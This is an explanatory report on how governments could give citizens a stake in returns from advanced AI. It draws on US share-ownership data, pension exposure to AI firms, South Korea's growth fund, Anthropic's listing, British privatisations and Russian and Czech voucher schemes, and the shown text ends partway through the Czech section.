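# Public vehicles that give citizens a stake in the returns from advanced AI

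## What it means to give citizens a stake in AI returns

A public stake in AI returns is a claim that citizens hold, directly or through the state, on part of the income and value that AI creates for companies. The vehicle is the legal and financial arrangement that holds the assets for citizens or passes the returns to them. Governments have run such vehicles for decades and have funded them with oil revenue, shares in state companies or tax money. Universal basic capital is a common name for the wider aim of giving everyone ownership of income-earning assets. Universal basic income, by contrast, is a regular cash payment that people receive without having to own anything.

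US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies that would fill a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and pay dividends to the public (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). President Trump has also taken up the idea of a public share in AI companies, telling reporters "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

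### How a company's gains reach people

An imaginary accounting firm sells $100 million of work a year, pays its staff $60 million, spends $20 million on rent, software and everything else, and has $20 million left as profit before tax. Its gains reach people in five ways. Staff receive wages. Customers gain when the firm's prices fall. The government taxes the profit and the wages, and spends the money. Shareholders, who own the firm, may receive a dividend, which is a cash payment out of profit. And if investors expect larger profits, the share price rises, making shareholders richer before they receive any cash.

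Now suppose that AI software costing $10 million a year replaces half of the staff. Wages fall to $30 million and profit doubles to $40 million. Of the $30 million that used to go to the displaced staff, $10 million now goes to the software company and $20 million to the accounting firm's owners, less tax. The displaced workers get none of it unless they own shares or the state taxes the profit and spends some of the money on them.

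The accounting firm and its AI supplier may not keep these gains. Rival accounting firms can buy the same software, and if they compete hard they will cut their prices until most of the extra $20 million has passed to customers. Competition among AI suppliers would reduce the other $10 million too. People would then gain mainly as consumers, and shares in AI companies would pay little. Ownership matters most if a few companies can keep their prices well above their costs while demand for human work falls. A public stake therefore works somewhat like insurance, paying most if profits go to a few owners and least if cheap AI has already lowered the cost of living. Nobody knows which of these will happen, and displaced staff may also find other work at similar pay, in which case most of their income would still come from wages.

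The state could tax companies instead of owning a stake in them. A profits tax already gives the public part of that extra $20 million, and the state loses no capital when share prices collapse. But a profits tax collects nothing until a company reports a profit, and a share can gain most of its value years before that. A legislature can also cut a tax rate in one budget. Whether a public fund is any harder to cut can only be judged from the record of actual funds.

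### Who owns shares now

The US Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of US households owned 88% of all household wealth in shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, excluding pensions and retirement accounts. The next four tenths owned 11% and the bottom half 0.6%, as Liverance reported in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026). 24/7 Wall St., the finance site that published the article, calculated that including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82%. If households owned the accounting firm in the same proportions as the Federal Reserve figures, $17.6 million of the extra $20 million would belong to the richest tenth and $120,000 to the entire bottom half.

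The 0.6% is a sharp drop from the 1.1% that the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* gave for the bottom half in every quarter from the second of 2025 to the first of 2026, but poorer households are unlikely to have sold almost half their shares in three months. The drop more likely comes from how the figures are estimated. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff take each group's share of assets from a survey of families that runs every three years, estimate the quarters in between, project forward from the latest survey, and then apply the shares to national totals. Results of the 2025 survey came out in October 2026, so the lower figure probably corrects a projection that had become inaccurate. Either way, the bottom half owns about 1% of these assets or less.

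Share ownership is concentrated even among the rich. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds, $4.4 trillion more than a year earlier (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*). The next 9% held $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*). The top 0.1% held $13.3 trillion, nearly half of the top 1%'s total (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*). These totals cover privately held corporations as well as listed ones, according to a note in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*. Including private companies matters for AI because its developers have grown enormous before selling any shares to the public.

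*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of American families owned stock in the 2025 survey, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% held shares directly. Among those families, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, because a small number of portfolios were very large. The number of shareholders is therefore a poor guide to who collects the gains.

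In the same survey, income inequality fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). But over the same three years, the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31%, to $3.6 million. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) attributes wealthier families' gains to the stock market. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth by the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, and *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026) describes the rally behind that record as AI-driven.

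### The AI shares that pension funds already hold

Some workers are linked to AI companies through their pension funds, though they never chose to be. US state and local pension funds, which cover teachers, police officers and civil servants, hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9% to 11% of their assets. The figures come from the Equable Institute, a pension research nonprofit, and were reported by John in *'There is no escaping'* (2026). The largest single holding is $47.3 billion in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI runs on. The true exposure is higher, because such counts miss private equity and money that outside managers invest, as Equable noted in *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). Staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion pension fund examined both its public and private holdings and estimated its AI exposure at 8% to 19%, according to Randazzo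 in *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions*.

Pension funds also invested early in AI developers. Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that large public pension funds stood to gain from the stock market listing of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, long before any proposal for a public stake could take effect. In Denmark, the pension company PKA expected its investment, made a couple of years earlier, to be worth 1.5 to 2 billion kroner more than it had paid, the newspaper B.T. reported in *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026).

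How much of this reaches the workers is less clear. Most US public pensions promise a sum that depends on salary and years of service, so a good year for Nvidia lowers what the school district has to pay in rather than raising a retired teacher's cheque. Losses raise the district's contributions. Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, and Anthony Randazzo, Equable's executive director, said the burden of such falls lands first on taxpayers and on public services such as schools. Workers may suffer later if the state trims future benefits or stops raising pensions with the cost of living. Workers also join these plans through their jobs, which AI may take away.

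### Four vehicles

Individual purchase is the most familiar way to give citizens a stake. They buy shares or fund units with their own money, and the state offers a discount or covers part of any loss. The buyer holds ordinary property, which a later government cannot easily take back, and the treasury may raise money from the sale. But people need savings to take part, so a discount does not help a family with no money to spare.

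The state can offer every citizen shares in a company, or vouchers that can buy them, for little or no money. But people who need cash, or who cannot tell what a share is worth, may sell at once to whoever offers a price. Ownership can then become concentrated in a few hands within a couple of years, even though everyone started with an equal share.

A pooled public fund, usually a sovereign wealth fund, belongs to the public as a whole. It may pay every resident an equal dividend, or it may pay individuals nothing and help finance the government's budget. Citizens have no shares of their own, so they can't sell too early or too cheaply, but they depend entirely on the people who manage the fund and the politicians who appoint them.

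An endowed account is an investment account in one person's name into which the state or a donor puts the first money. The owner usually cannot withdraw the money until a set age. Most schemes so far have been for children, but *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. Under automatic enrolment, people are included without applying unless they opt out. Even then, a parent or account holder may later have to claim the account, which means taking control of it, and some never do.

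### Five choices behind every vehicle

Every vehicle needs assets, and somebody bears their cost. A state can hand over companies it already owns, buy shares with tax revenue, borrow to buy them (which is profitable only if the shares return more than the interest), accept gifts, or compel companies to transfer stock. Compelled transfers invite legal challenges. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a congressional report warned that the Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges. Compelled transfers can also affect unexpected people. When a company issues new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller part of it, which is called dilution. If a law made a company issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the public, every earlier holder's portion would halve, including the portions of teachers' pension funds.

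Whoever holds title to the assets, meaning the person or body whose name is on them, can normally vote the shares and sell them, while a citizen with only a claim on the proceeds can do neither. Pension savers are already in this position. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a campaigning organisation, reports in *Saving for the future or threatening the future* that at least 182 pension funds in various countries have invested in companies that develop high-risk AI, and that the savers appear not to know it.

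Designers must also decide whether to include citizens or all residents, adults or children, and everyone alive or only those born after a certain date. A narrower group means more money for each member but leaves out more people, who have no reason to defend the scheme.

A fund also has to choose what to own. It could hold shares only in the companies that build AI models, add chip makers and data centres, or buy the whole stock market. PKA's gain shows the potential reward of backing a single developer early, while Nvidia's performance in the autumn shows the risk of relying on one company. There is a good argument for a broad portfolio, because nobody can say today whether the profits from AI will end up with model developers, their suppliers or ordinary firms like the accountants above. The type of share also matters, since some carry no vote.

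Finally, designers decide what the vehicle pays out and when. An endowed account may pay one lump sum when its owner turns eighteen. A pooled fund needs a payout rule, which sets how much of the fund the state may spend or distribute each year.

### How much a fund can pay

For a fund that pays everyone equally, the arithmetic is short:

yearly payment per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ population

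A fund of $1 trillion that pays out 5% a year distributes $50 billion annually, or about $147 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports a figure of $1,000 a year for the Sanders plan, which comes from the same calculation with a fund of about $7 trillion. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate, a fund would need almost $82 trillion. By comparison, the richest tenth of American households held about $49 trillion of shares and funds outside retirement accounts in the third quarter of 2025.

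A fund cannot simply raise its payout rate to close the gap. If nobody adds money, the fund's value next year is this year's value × (1 + return − payout rate). A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation and pays out 5% shrinks by 1% a year, and after about seventy years both the fund and the payment will have lost half their purchasing power. Population growth reduces each person's payment further.

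Share prices can change payments much more quickly. If the $1 trillion fund had held only Nvidia shares at the October 2026 peak, the payment would have fallen from $147 to about $77 by November 20. Many funds reduce such swings by applying the rate to an average of several years' values. Young companies also often reinvest everything and pay no dividend, so a fund that holds only their shares has to sell some each year to pay citizens, which shrinks its stake in the companies.

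### Four tests

Participation is the share of eligible people who hold the asset or receive the money, broken down by income group. The breakdown matters because a scheme can sign up millions of people and still miss most of the poor.

The inequality test is whether the vehicle narrows the gaps in income and wealth between rich and poor, after counting who paid for it. An equal payment raises lower incomes by a larger percentage. For example, $147 adds 1% to an income of $14,700 but 0.1% to an income of $147,000. The effect on wealth is harder to judge, because statistics that add up households' own assets leave out a pooled public fund. No household owns a piece of the fund, even if it pays a dividend every year.

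Capture happens when politicians, managers, companies or other insiders steer a vehicle to their own ends. A minister might press a fund to rescue a failing employer in a marginal district, or managers who know what the company is worth might buy citizens' shares cheaply. An AI company that appoints the board of its own public fund would raise the same worry.

Political durability means that the vehicle and its payments survive budget pressure and changes of government. A government may keep the fund but stop the payments. The risk tends to be greatest in a recession, when tax revenue falls, share prices are low, and the fund is the largest pool of money the treasury can draw on.

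## Citizens buying shares: British privatisation and South Korea's growth fund

Britain held the largest trial of citizens buying shares individually. Margaret Thatcher's government, which took office in 1979, sold dozens of state companies and set out to turn ordinary households into shareholders. South Korea began a smaller experiment in 2026 with a fund that invests in AI and chips. In November of that year, American households could buy shares in the AI developer Anthropic when it listed on the stock market. In all three cases, people had to invest their own money.

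### British Telecom and British Gas

In November 1984 the government sold just over half of British Telecom, the state telephone company, at 130p a share. More than 2 million people bought shares. They paid 50p a share at first and the rest in two instalments of 40p, the last in April 1986. The minimum purchase was 200 shares, so £100 was enough to start. Buyers who kept their shares could choose between vouchers towards their phone bills and one free share for every ten they still held after three years.

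The government then sold British Gas in December 1986, after an advertising campaign in which characters urged one another to "tell Sid" about the offer. Shares cost 135p each, again with 50p down, and the minimum purchase was 100 shares. About 4.5 million people bought them, roughly one British adult in ten.

The discount came from the offer price, which the government set below what the market would pay. British Telecom's part-paid shares cost 50p and closed at 93p on the first day of trading, a gain of 86% on the money paid so far and 33% on the full price of 130p. British Gas's part-paid shares closed at about 62p, a gain of around 9% on the full price. Taxpayers bore the cost, about £1.3 billion for British Telecom, and part of the benefit went to pension funds and foreign investors who had also bought at the offer price.

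Many small buyers soon sold. British Aerospace, an earlier and smaller sale, had 158,000 shareholders in 1981 and about 27,000 a year later. The two big sales, British Telecom and British Gas, retained more. British Telecom lost about a quarter of its shareholders in the first year, and British Gas lost about a third within two years. The rewards for holding on probably encouraged people to keep their shares, as did dealing charges, which would have taken much of the profit on 100 or 200 shares.

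A low price could not protect buyers from a falling market. In October 1987 the government offered its remaining shares in the oil company BP at 330p, with 120p payable up front. The stock market crashed before trading in them began, and the part-paid shares opened at around 85p. The Bank of England then offered to buy them back at 70p, which limited the buyers' losses.

### More shareholders, but a smaller share of the market

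The number of people in Britain who owned shares rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million by the early 1990s, but the proportion of the market held by individuals kept falling. Individuals held 54% of UK listed shares by value in 1963, 28% in 1981, about 20% in 1990 and 10.8% in 2022, according to official surveys now published by the Office for National Statistics.

Both sets of figures can be true because one counts people and the other counts money. More than half of the new shareholders owned shares in only one company, often the minimum amount. Even if the 8 million new shareholders had each held £1,000 of shares in 1990, a generous assumption, together they would have owned £8 billion of a market worth roughly £450 billion, or less than 2%. Over the same decade, richer individuals sold far more than that while pension funds and insurers bought. Foreign investors later became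 the largest owners, with about 58% of the market by 2022.

The fall overstates what households lost, since many owned shares indirectly through those pension funds and insurers. But the sales did little to spread direct ownership, measured by value. Thatcher's government had created millions of very small shareholders, who were more likely to be managers and professionals than unskilled workers.

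### South Korea's National Growth Fund

South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, announced the National Growth Fund in September 2025. The fund would invest 150 trillion won (about $113 billion at December 2026 exchange rates) in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, robotics and other strategic industries over five years, according to the commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). Half the money would come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors.

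Most of the money in South Korea's National Growth Fund is for infrastructure and loans, not shares. The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) lists 50 trillion won for infrastructure, 50 trillion for low-interest loans and 50 trillion for equity, including 15 trillion for direct investment. By the end of November 2026 the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms, and officials planned to provide over 10 trillion in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026).

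The state planned to sell the public 2% of South Korea's growth fund by offering 600 billion won of units a year for five years, or 3 trillion won in all. Strong demand led the FSC to bring a second sale forward to autumn 2026. Buyers choose among three funds managed by Mirae Asset, Samsung and KB, but the choice hardly matters because all three invest in the same ten sub-funds.

The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Worth 600 Billion Won Launches on May 22* sets out the terms the FSC announced in May 2026. Each sub-fund must put at least 60% of its money into strategic industries. At least 30% must go as new money to unlisted companies or technology firms on the Kosdaq, South Korea's market for smaller companies. Only 10% may go to companies on the main KOSPI index under the strategic heading, so buyers mostly do not get shares in Samsung Electronics or other established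 chip makers. Managers can invest the remaining 40% freely. Fees are about 1.2% a year, and the target return is 6% a year.

One person can invest up to 100 million won a year and 200 million over five years through a special tax-favoured account, or 30 million a year through an ordinary account. The minimum is between 100,000 and 1 million won (roughly $70 to $700), depending on the bank or broker, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Sales Begin on May 22*. Buyers must pay the full amount at once, unlike the British buyers, who paid in instalments. They cannot redeem their units for five years. The units trade on the stock exchange, but anyone who transfers them within three years may have to repay the tax relief.

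The tax relief lets investors deduct from their taxable income 40% of the first 30 million won invested, 20% of the next 20 million and 10% of the next 20 million, up to a maximum deduction of 18 million won. Dividends are taxed separately at 9%. The deduction is worth more to people who pay higher tax rates, which in South Korea run from 6% to 45%. Someone taxed at 35% who invests 70 million won saves 6.3 million won, or 9% of the investment, while someone taxed at 6% who invests 1 million won saves 24,000 won, or 2.4%. The FSC denies the relief to anyone whose investment income was high enough to face comprehensive taxation between 2023 and 2025, which excludes some very rich savers.

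### What the loss cover is worth

The state puts its own money into the same pool as the public's and agrees to lose it first. In the first sale, the public put in 600 billion won and the state 120 billion. The managers of the ten sub-funds added a little of their own, which also absorbs losses before the public's money does. Together, the state's and managers' contributions made up between 17.5% and 20.5% of each sub-fund, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Launches on the 22nd*. Press reports often described the state as covering "20% of losses", which wrongly suggests that it repays a fifth of whatever a buyer loses.

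A buyer loses nothing until the fall is larger than this cushion. Beyond that point, the remaining loss falls on the public's smaller part of the pool:

buyer's loss = (fall − cushion) ÷ (1 − cushion)

For someone who invests 1 million won, before fees and tax relief, the losses are as follows.

| Fall in the fund | Loss without cover | Loss with a 17.5% cushion | Loss with a 20.5% cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
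| 10% | 100,000 won | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 400,000 won | about 273,000 won | about 245,000 won |

The cover removes all of a 10% loss but only about a third of a 40% loss. Someone who assumed that the state covers the first 20 points of a 40% loss would expect to lose 20%, but would lose 25% to 27%. Fees would take about another 60,000 won over five years, which is about what the tax relief on 1 million won is worth to someone taxed at 15%.

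The cover also applies to each sub-fund separately. If one sub-fund falls 15% while another rises 15%, the cover absorbs the first loss and buyers still benefit from the second fund's gain. This happened in the first three months. By September 11, 2026, the ten sub-funds' returns ranged from −19.86% to +3.15%, but the public's units were up 0.5%, according to *국민참여성장펀드 첫 수익률 0.5%…자펀드 최대 20% 손실에도 정부가 방어* (박, 2026). The managers had invested only 46% of the money by then and kept most of the rest in cash, which also limited losses. The units had earlier fallen as much as 3.9% below their starting value, according to *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns* (Jun, 2026).

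A 40% fall is plausible. By late November 2026 the KOSPI was 47.63% below its June 19 record (Lee, 2026, *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout*). The fund will have fallen less than that if it still held a lot of cash, but small technology companies are usually riskier than the index. The state's cushion could run out well before the units mature in 2031.

### Who bought the Korean units

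The first sale opened on May 22, 2026 and sold out within a week. About 30,000 people, fewer than one South Korean in 1,500, invested an average of 19.83 million won each (about $14,000), according to Park (2026), in *People's Participation Growth Fund Sells Out 600 Billion Won in a Week*. The size of the sale capped the number of buyers, so low take-up does not mean low interest. But even if the state sells all 3 trillion won, only about 150,000 people will be able to buy at the same average investment.

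Buyers were mostly middle-aged. People in their fifties made up 34% of buyers and put in 39% of the money, while people in their twenties and thirties made up 19.5% and put in 13%, according to FSC data reported in *Why young Koreans are less interested in $420 mil. state-backed equity fund* (Lee, 2026). Younger people have less money to spare and are more likely to need it within five years. Some may also have preferred to buy shares directly while the market was rising.

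The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Sells Out, Set to Return in September* reported that people with low incomes bought 35% of the units in the first sale, more than the 20% the FSC had reserved for them. But "low income" meant earning 50 million won a year or less, which is more than the average South Korean employee earns. Those 11,677 buyers invested an average of about 18 million won, more than a third of a year's pay even for someone at the 50 million won limit. They had modest earnings but substantial savings, their own or perhaps their family's. The published figures do not break buyers down by wealth, which would be more informative.

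For the second sale, which ended on October 15, the FSC reserved half of the units for low-income buyers during the first week and excluded everyone who had bought before. Low-income buyers' share still fell to 26.5%, according to 안 (2026), in *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐*. They bought about 138 billion won of units, less than half of the 300 billion set aside for them. The sale raised 519.8 billion won against a target of 600 billion. Share prices had been falling for months, and the Kosdaq dropped more than 8% on the last day of the sale, so people with little to spare had good reason not to buy, even with units reserved for them.

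The state's help goes to buyers in proportion to what they invest. In the first sale the state put 120 billion won at risk, or about 4 million won per buyer on average. Someone who invested 100 million won had about 20 million won of state money protecting the investment, while someone who invested 100,000 won had 20,000. People who bought nothing got no protection, though their taxes helped pay for it. Digital Today reported that critics had raised a similar objection to the tax relief before the launch, arguing that few low- or middle-income families could lock up the 70 million won needed for the full deduction.

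### Buying into Anthropic

A stock market listing involves no state help, but it lets ordinary investors buy shares that were previously available mainly to funds, employees and wealthy individuals. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 was the largest ever. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*.

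The company set aside up to 20% of those shares for retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own money (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is up to 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion at the offer price. Individuals who were not allotted any had to wait until trading began to buy them. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), but fell within minutes and closed at $97.17.

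A $1,000 investment at the offer price was worth $1,171 by the end of the day, while the same amount invested at the opening price was worth $871. Buyers got the offer price only if a broker had given them an allotment. As with British Telecom, the first-day gain went to people who could buy at the fixed price. Anthropic's existing owners bore the cost of its low offer price, whereas in Britain taxpayers did.

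Investors who bought in before the listing, such as the Danish pension company PKA, could do better still, but individuals mostly could not invest that early. SpaceX, which invests heavily in AI, had listed in June, but *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) described Anthropic's listing as the first chance for individual investors to buy into frontier AI. By then, private investors had already captured the gains from Anthropic's growth from a start-up into one of the world's most valuable companies.

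Buying on the first day has often been a poor deal. Phillips compared the first-day closing prices of the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's onward with their later prices. After six months, Arm, the chip designer, was up and the other five were down. Three of the six lost more than half their value within a year. Six cases are too few to predict anything about Anthropic, but they show that being able to buy shares at a listing does not guarantee a share in the gains from AI.

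Households that wait will probably end up owning some Anthropic shares anyway. Index funds, which buy every company in a market index, will add the shares over time, and many American workplace retirement plans hold such funds (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Owning shares through these funds spreads the risk across hundreds of companies and doesn't depend on being allotted shares, but it leaves out people who have no retirement account.

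### What buyers own and who cannot buy

The case for having citizens buy shares is that they can choose whether to buy and when to sell, they get a shareholder vote, and a later government would struggle to seize what millions of people have paid for.

British shareholders got most of this. They could sell on the first day or keep their shares for decades, and the Labour government elected in 1997 did not take the shares away. But it levied a one-off tax of about £5.2 billion on the privatised utilities, arguing that the Conservatives had sold them too cheaply. The companies paid the tax, so the cost fell on whoever owned the shares in 1997, and people who had sold for a quick profit in 1984 paid nothing. Shareholders' votes also carried little weight, since someone with 200 British Telecom shares held 200 out of 6 billion.

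Korean buyers got less. They own units in a fund whose managers choose the companies and hold the votes. They cannot redeem for five years, and if they sell on the exchange they may get less than the underlying investments are worth. The state also decides where most of the money goes, because the fund exists mainly to finance strategic industries. That is a mild form of capture if the state's priorities and the savers' interests diverge, for example if small technology firms need the money but offer poor returns. The buyers accepted these terms voluntarily, and the FSC told banks to explain them thoroughly.

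A household with no savings has little real choice about buying shares. British Gas made the entry price about as low as a share sale can, yet the £50 deposit was more than a week and a half of unemployment benefit for a single person in 1986. A family could borrow or go without something else, but its reward would have been small. The first-day gain, before dealing charges, was about £12 on 100 shares and about £120 on 1,000.

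Governments can lower the minimum purchase, spread the payments or cover some of buyers' losses, but these measures all give more to people who buy more. A quota reserved for low-income buyers has the same weakness. In the second Korean sale, they left more than half of theirs unused. Selling shares can give savers a stake in AI companies, and it may be the most secure kind of stake for them. To reach people who have nothing to invest, a state has to give shares away or sell them for almost nothing, as Russia and Bolivia did in the 1990s.

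## Shares of state companies given to citizens: Russia and Bolivia

Russia and Bolivia both gave citizens a claim on state companies in the 1990s. Russia handed out vouchers that people could exchange for shares or sell for cash. Bolivia put the citizens' shares into one fund, where no citizen could sell them, and promised adults a yearly payment once they turned 65.

### How the Russian voucher worked

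Russia's first plan, a law of July 1991, promised each citizen a personal account that the state would fill with credits for buying state property. The holder could leave the account to an heir but could not sell it. The government never applied the law, according to a review of the privatisations by the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit office. The reformers around President Boris Yeltsin wanted a quick handover that would win public support while their other reforms were causing hardship, and in August 1992 Yeltsin introduced tradable vouchers by decree.

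Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles, about $40 when distribution began in October 1992, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*. Everyone, including children, could collect one from a savings bank for 25 rubles, about five US cents. By the end of January 1993 people had picked up almost 97% of the vouchers. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* puts the number of recipients at about 144 million, a level of participation that no sale of shares has come close to.

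The number of shares a voucher bought depended on the bids at auction, not on the voucher's face value. A state company first became a joint-stock company, with shares that each had a book value of 1,000 rubles. It then offered some of them at an auction in its home city, where bidders could pay only with vouchers. If bidders handed in 5,000 vouchers for 10,000 shares, each voucher bought two shares. Up to June 1993, a voucher bought 1.8 shares on average.

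Holders could bid with the voucher at an auction themselves or use it to buy shares in their own employer. They could also sell it or exchange it for shares in a voucher fund, a private company that bid with the vouchers it collected. The largest Moscow exchange soon traded 60,000 to 100,000 vouchers a day.

Vouchers traded for less than $10 through the first half of 1993. At that price, ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees and a large piece of land in Moscow, was valued at about $16 million, and all of Russian industry at $5 billion to $10 billion.

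Outdated machinery was only part of the reason for this. Buyers also expected very little of the profit to reach outside shareholders, because managers could sell a company's assets cheaply to their own firms, employees could take the profits as wages and benefits, and the state could tax the company heavily or take it back. So a family that sold its vouchers for a few dollars each was not obviously making a mistake.

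### How insiders gained control

Before outsiders could bid, each company's managers and workers chose a package of shares. By July 1993, staff at 78% of newly formed joint-stock companies had chosen the right to buy 51% of the shares, all with votes, at 1.7 times their book value of July 1992. Prices in Russia rose roughly ninefold in 1993, so the shares soon cost staff very little in real terms. Staff could pay with vouchers as well as cash. At face value, one voucher covered almost six shares in their own company, while it bought an outsider fewer than two shares at the average auction. Staff at most of the other companies chose to receive 25% of the shares free, without votes.

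The Accounts Chamber criticised these terms for shutting out people who worked in hospitals, schools, science and public administration, who received only the voucher because their employers had no shares to offer. The reformers accepted the terms because managers and workers already controlled the companies in practice, and their lobbies in parliament could have blocked the whole programme. The rules therefore gave insiders a large part of the shares before ordinary citizens had decided whether to sell.

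In two small surveys of privatised companies in 1993, covering 55 firms in all, managers and workers together owned 70% of the average company in one survey and 61% in the other. Outsiders owned 14% and 19%, and the state held most of the rest. Managers alone owned about 17% in the survey that counted them separately, although the official packages usually gave them 5% to 10%. They had bought more shares at the auctions and from their own workers, sometimes with loans from the company. Many also persuaded workers to hand over their votes.

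Some managers tried to keep rival bidders away. The management of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow listed it for auction under another name, presumably to buy the shares cheaply. Buyers recognised it anyway, and the hotel, which had 154 employees, became the second most valuable company auctioned up to that point.

Rules to protect outside shareholders in Russia were weak or missing. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that rapid mass privatisation tends to produce massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling owners trade with the company on terms that enrich themselves. All three legal scholars had previously supported rapid privatisation.

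### What people did with their vouchers

The vouchers expired in mid-1994. *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, in The Moscow Times, reports a poll taken shortly before then that asked 1,201 people what they had done with theirs. Of those polled, 30% had sold their voucher, 28% had given it to a voucher fund, 10% had bought shares in the company where they worked and 8% had bought shares in other companies. Another 12% had given the voucher away, and 12% said they would do nothing with it. So fewer than one in five had used a voucher to become direct shareholders.

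Sellers received as little as 3,600 rubles for a voucher in the summer of 1993 and as much as 42,000 in March 1994, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. At the time of the poll a voucher sold for about 27,000 rubles, which The Moscow Times compared to the price of a meal at Pizza Hut.

Citizens who gave their vouchers to a fund often did little better. About 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the shares in privatised companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. Funds had to bid at the open auctions, while insiders bought in closed sales at much lower prices.

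Small stakes also gave the funds little influence. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds with holdings in about 5,000 companies for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that the funds had a relatively small effect on how insiders ran those companies. Some funds were frauds. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* described almost daily television reports of unlicensed funds that had collapsed and directors who had vanished with the money.

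By July 1994 about 40 million Russians owned shares and two thirds of industry was private, according to *Privatizing Russia* by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who all took part in the reform. Russia had more than three times as many shareholders as Britain had after a decade of share sales, but in both countries the number of shareholders was a poor guide to who owned most of the value.

ARKA's *The Worth of Voucher* (2007) notes that a few people made good money by exchanging vouchers for shares in big companies, though there were few chances to do so. The best shares to get were those of the gas company Gazprom. It distributed 58.9% of its shares for vouchers, but 15% went to its workers and 10% to the company itself. The company later sold its 10% very cheaply to firms owned largely by its executives' relatives and associates. The remaining 33.9% went to the public auctions and was worth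 about $1.5 billion at Gazprom's market value in October 1995, or roughly $10 for each voucher recipient.

An investment of $10 that tracked the main Russian share index from November 1995 would have grown to about $350 by May 2008. But most voucher holders who kept shares had them in ordinary factories or in funds, not in the large companies that made up the index. And nobody selling a voucher in 1993 could have foreseen that growth, which followed a crash in 1998.

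### The loans-for-shares auctions

The best-known scandal of Russia's privatization came after the vouchers had expired, though many accounts trace the country's billionaires to vouchers. In 1995 and 1996 the government borrowed about $800 million from well-connected businessmen and company managers and gave them shares in 12 large companies as security. When it did not repay the loans, the lenders auctioned the shares, usually to themselves, and citizens had no part in the sales.

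*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) argues that Russia's loans-for-shares auctions were rigged but involved a small part of the market. The shares were worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or 8% to 10% of the Russian stock market at the time. Three of the best-known tycoons received discounts worth about $185 million in total on their main purchases. By comparison, Gazprom's managers and workers had received shares worth at least $1 billion in return for vouchers. Only eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 *Forbes* list of billionaires had anything to do with the auctions.

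Treisman had earlier written about privatisation with Andrei Shleifer, who helped design the voucher programme. Treisman's figures also use the depressed share prices of 1995, which understate how much the buyers eventually gained. Still, the comparison with Gazprom suggests that insiders had already taken much during the voucher stage. Russia's inequality also rose in those years because inflation wiped out household savings and well-connected traders made fortunes from exports.

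### Czech voucher funds

The Czech Republic ran a voucher programme with much weaker privileges for insiders, and people still lost out. Czechs paid about $35 for a booklet of points, which they could use to bid for shares or assign to investment funds. The first round began in 1992, when the country was still part of Czechoslovakia, and the second ended in 1994. In a later survey of about 1,400 people who had been old enough to take part, about 85% had joined the first round, and more than half of those had given all their points to funds.

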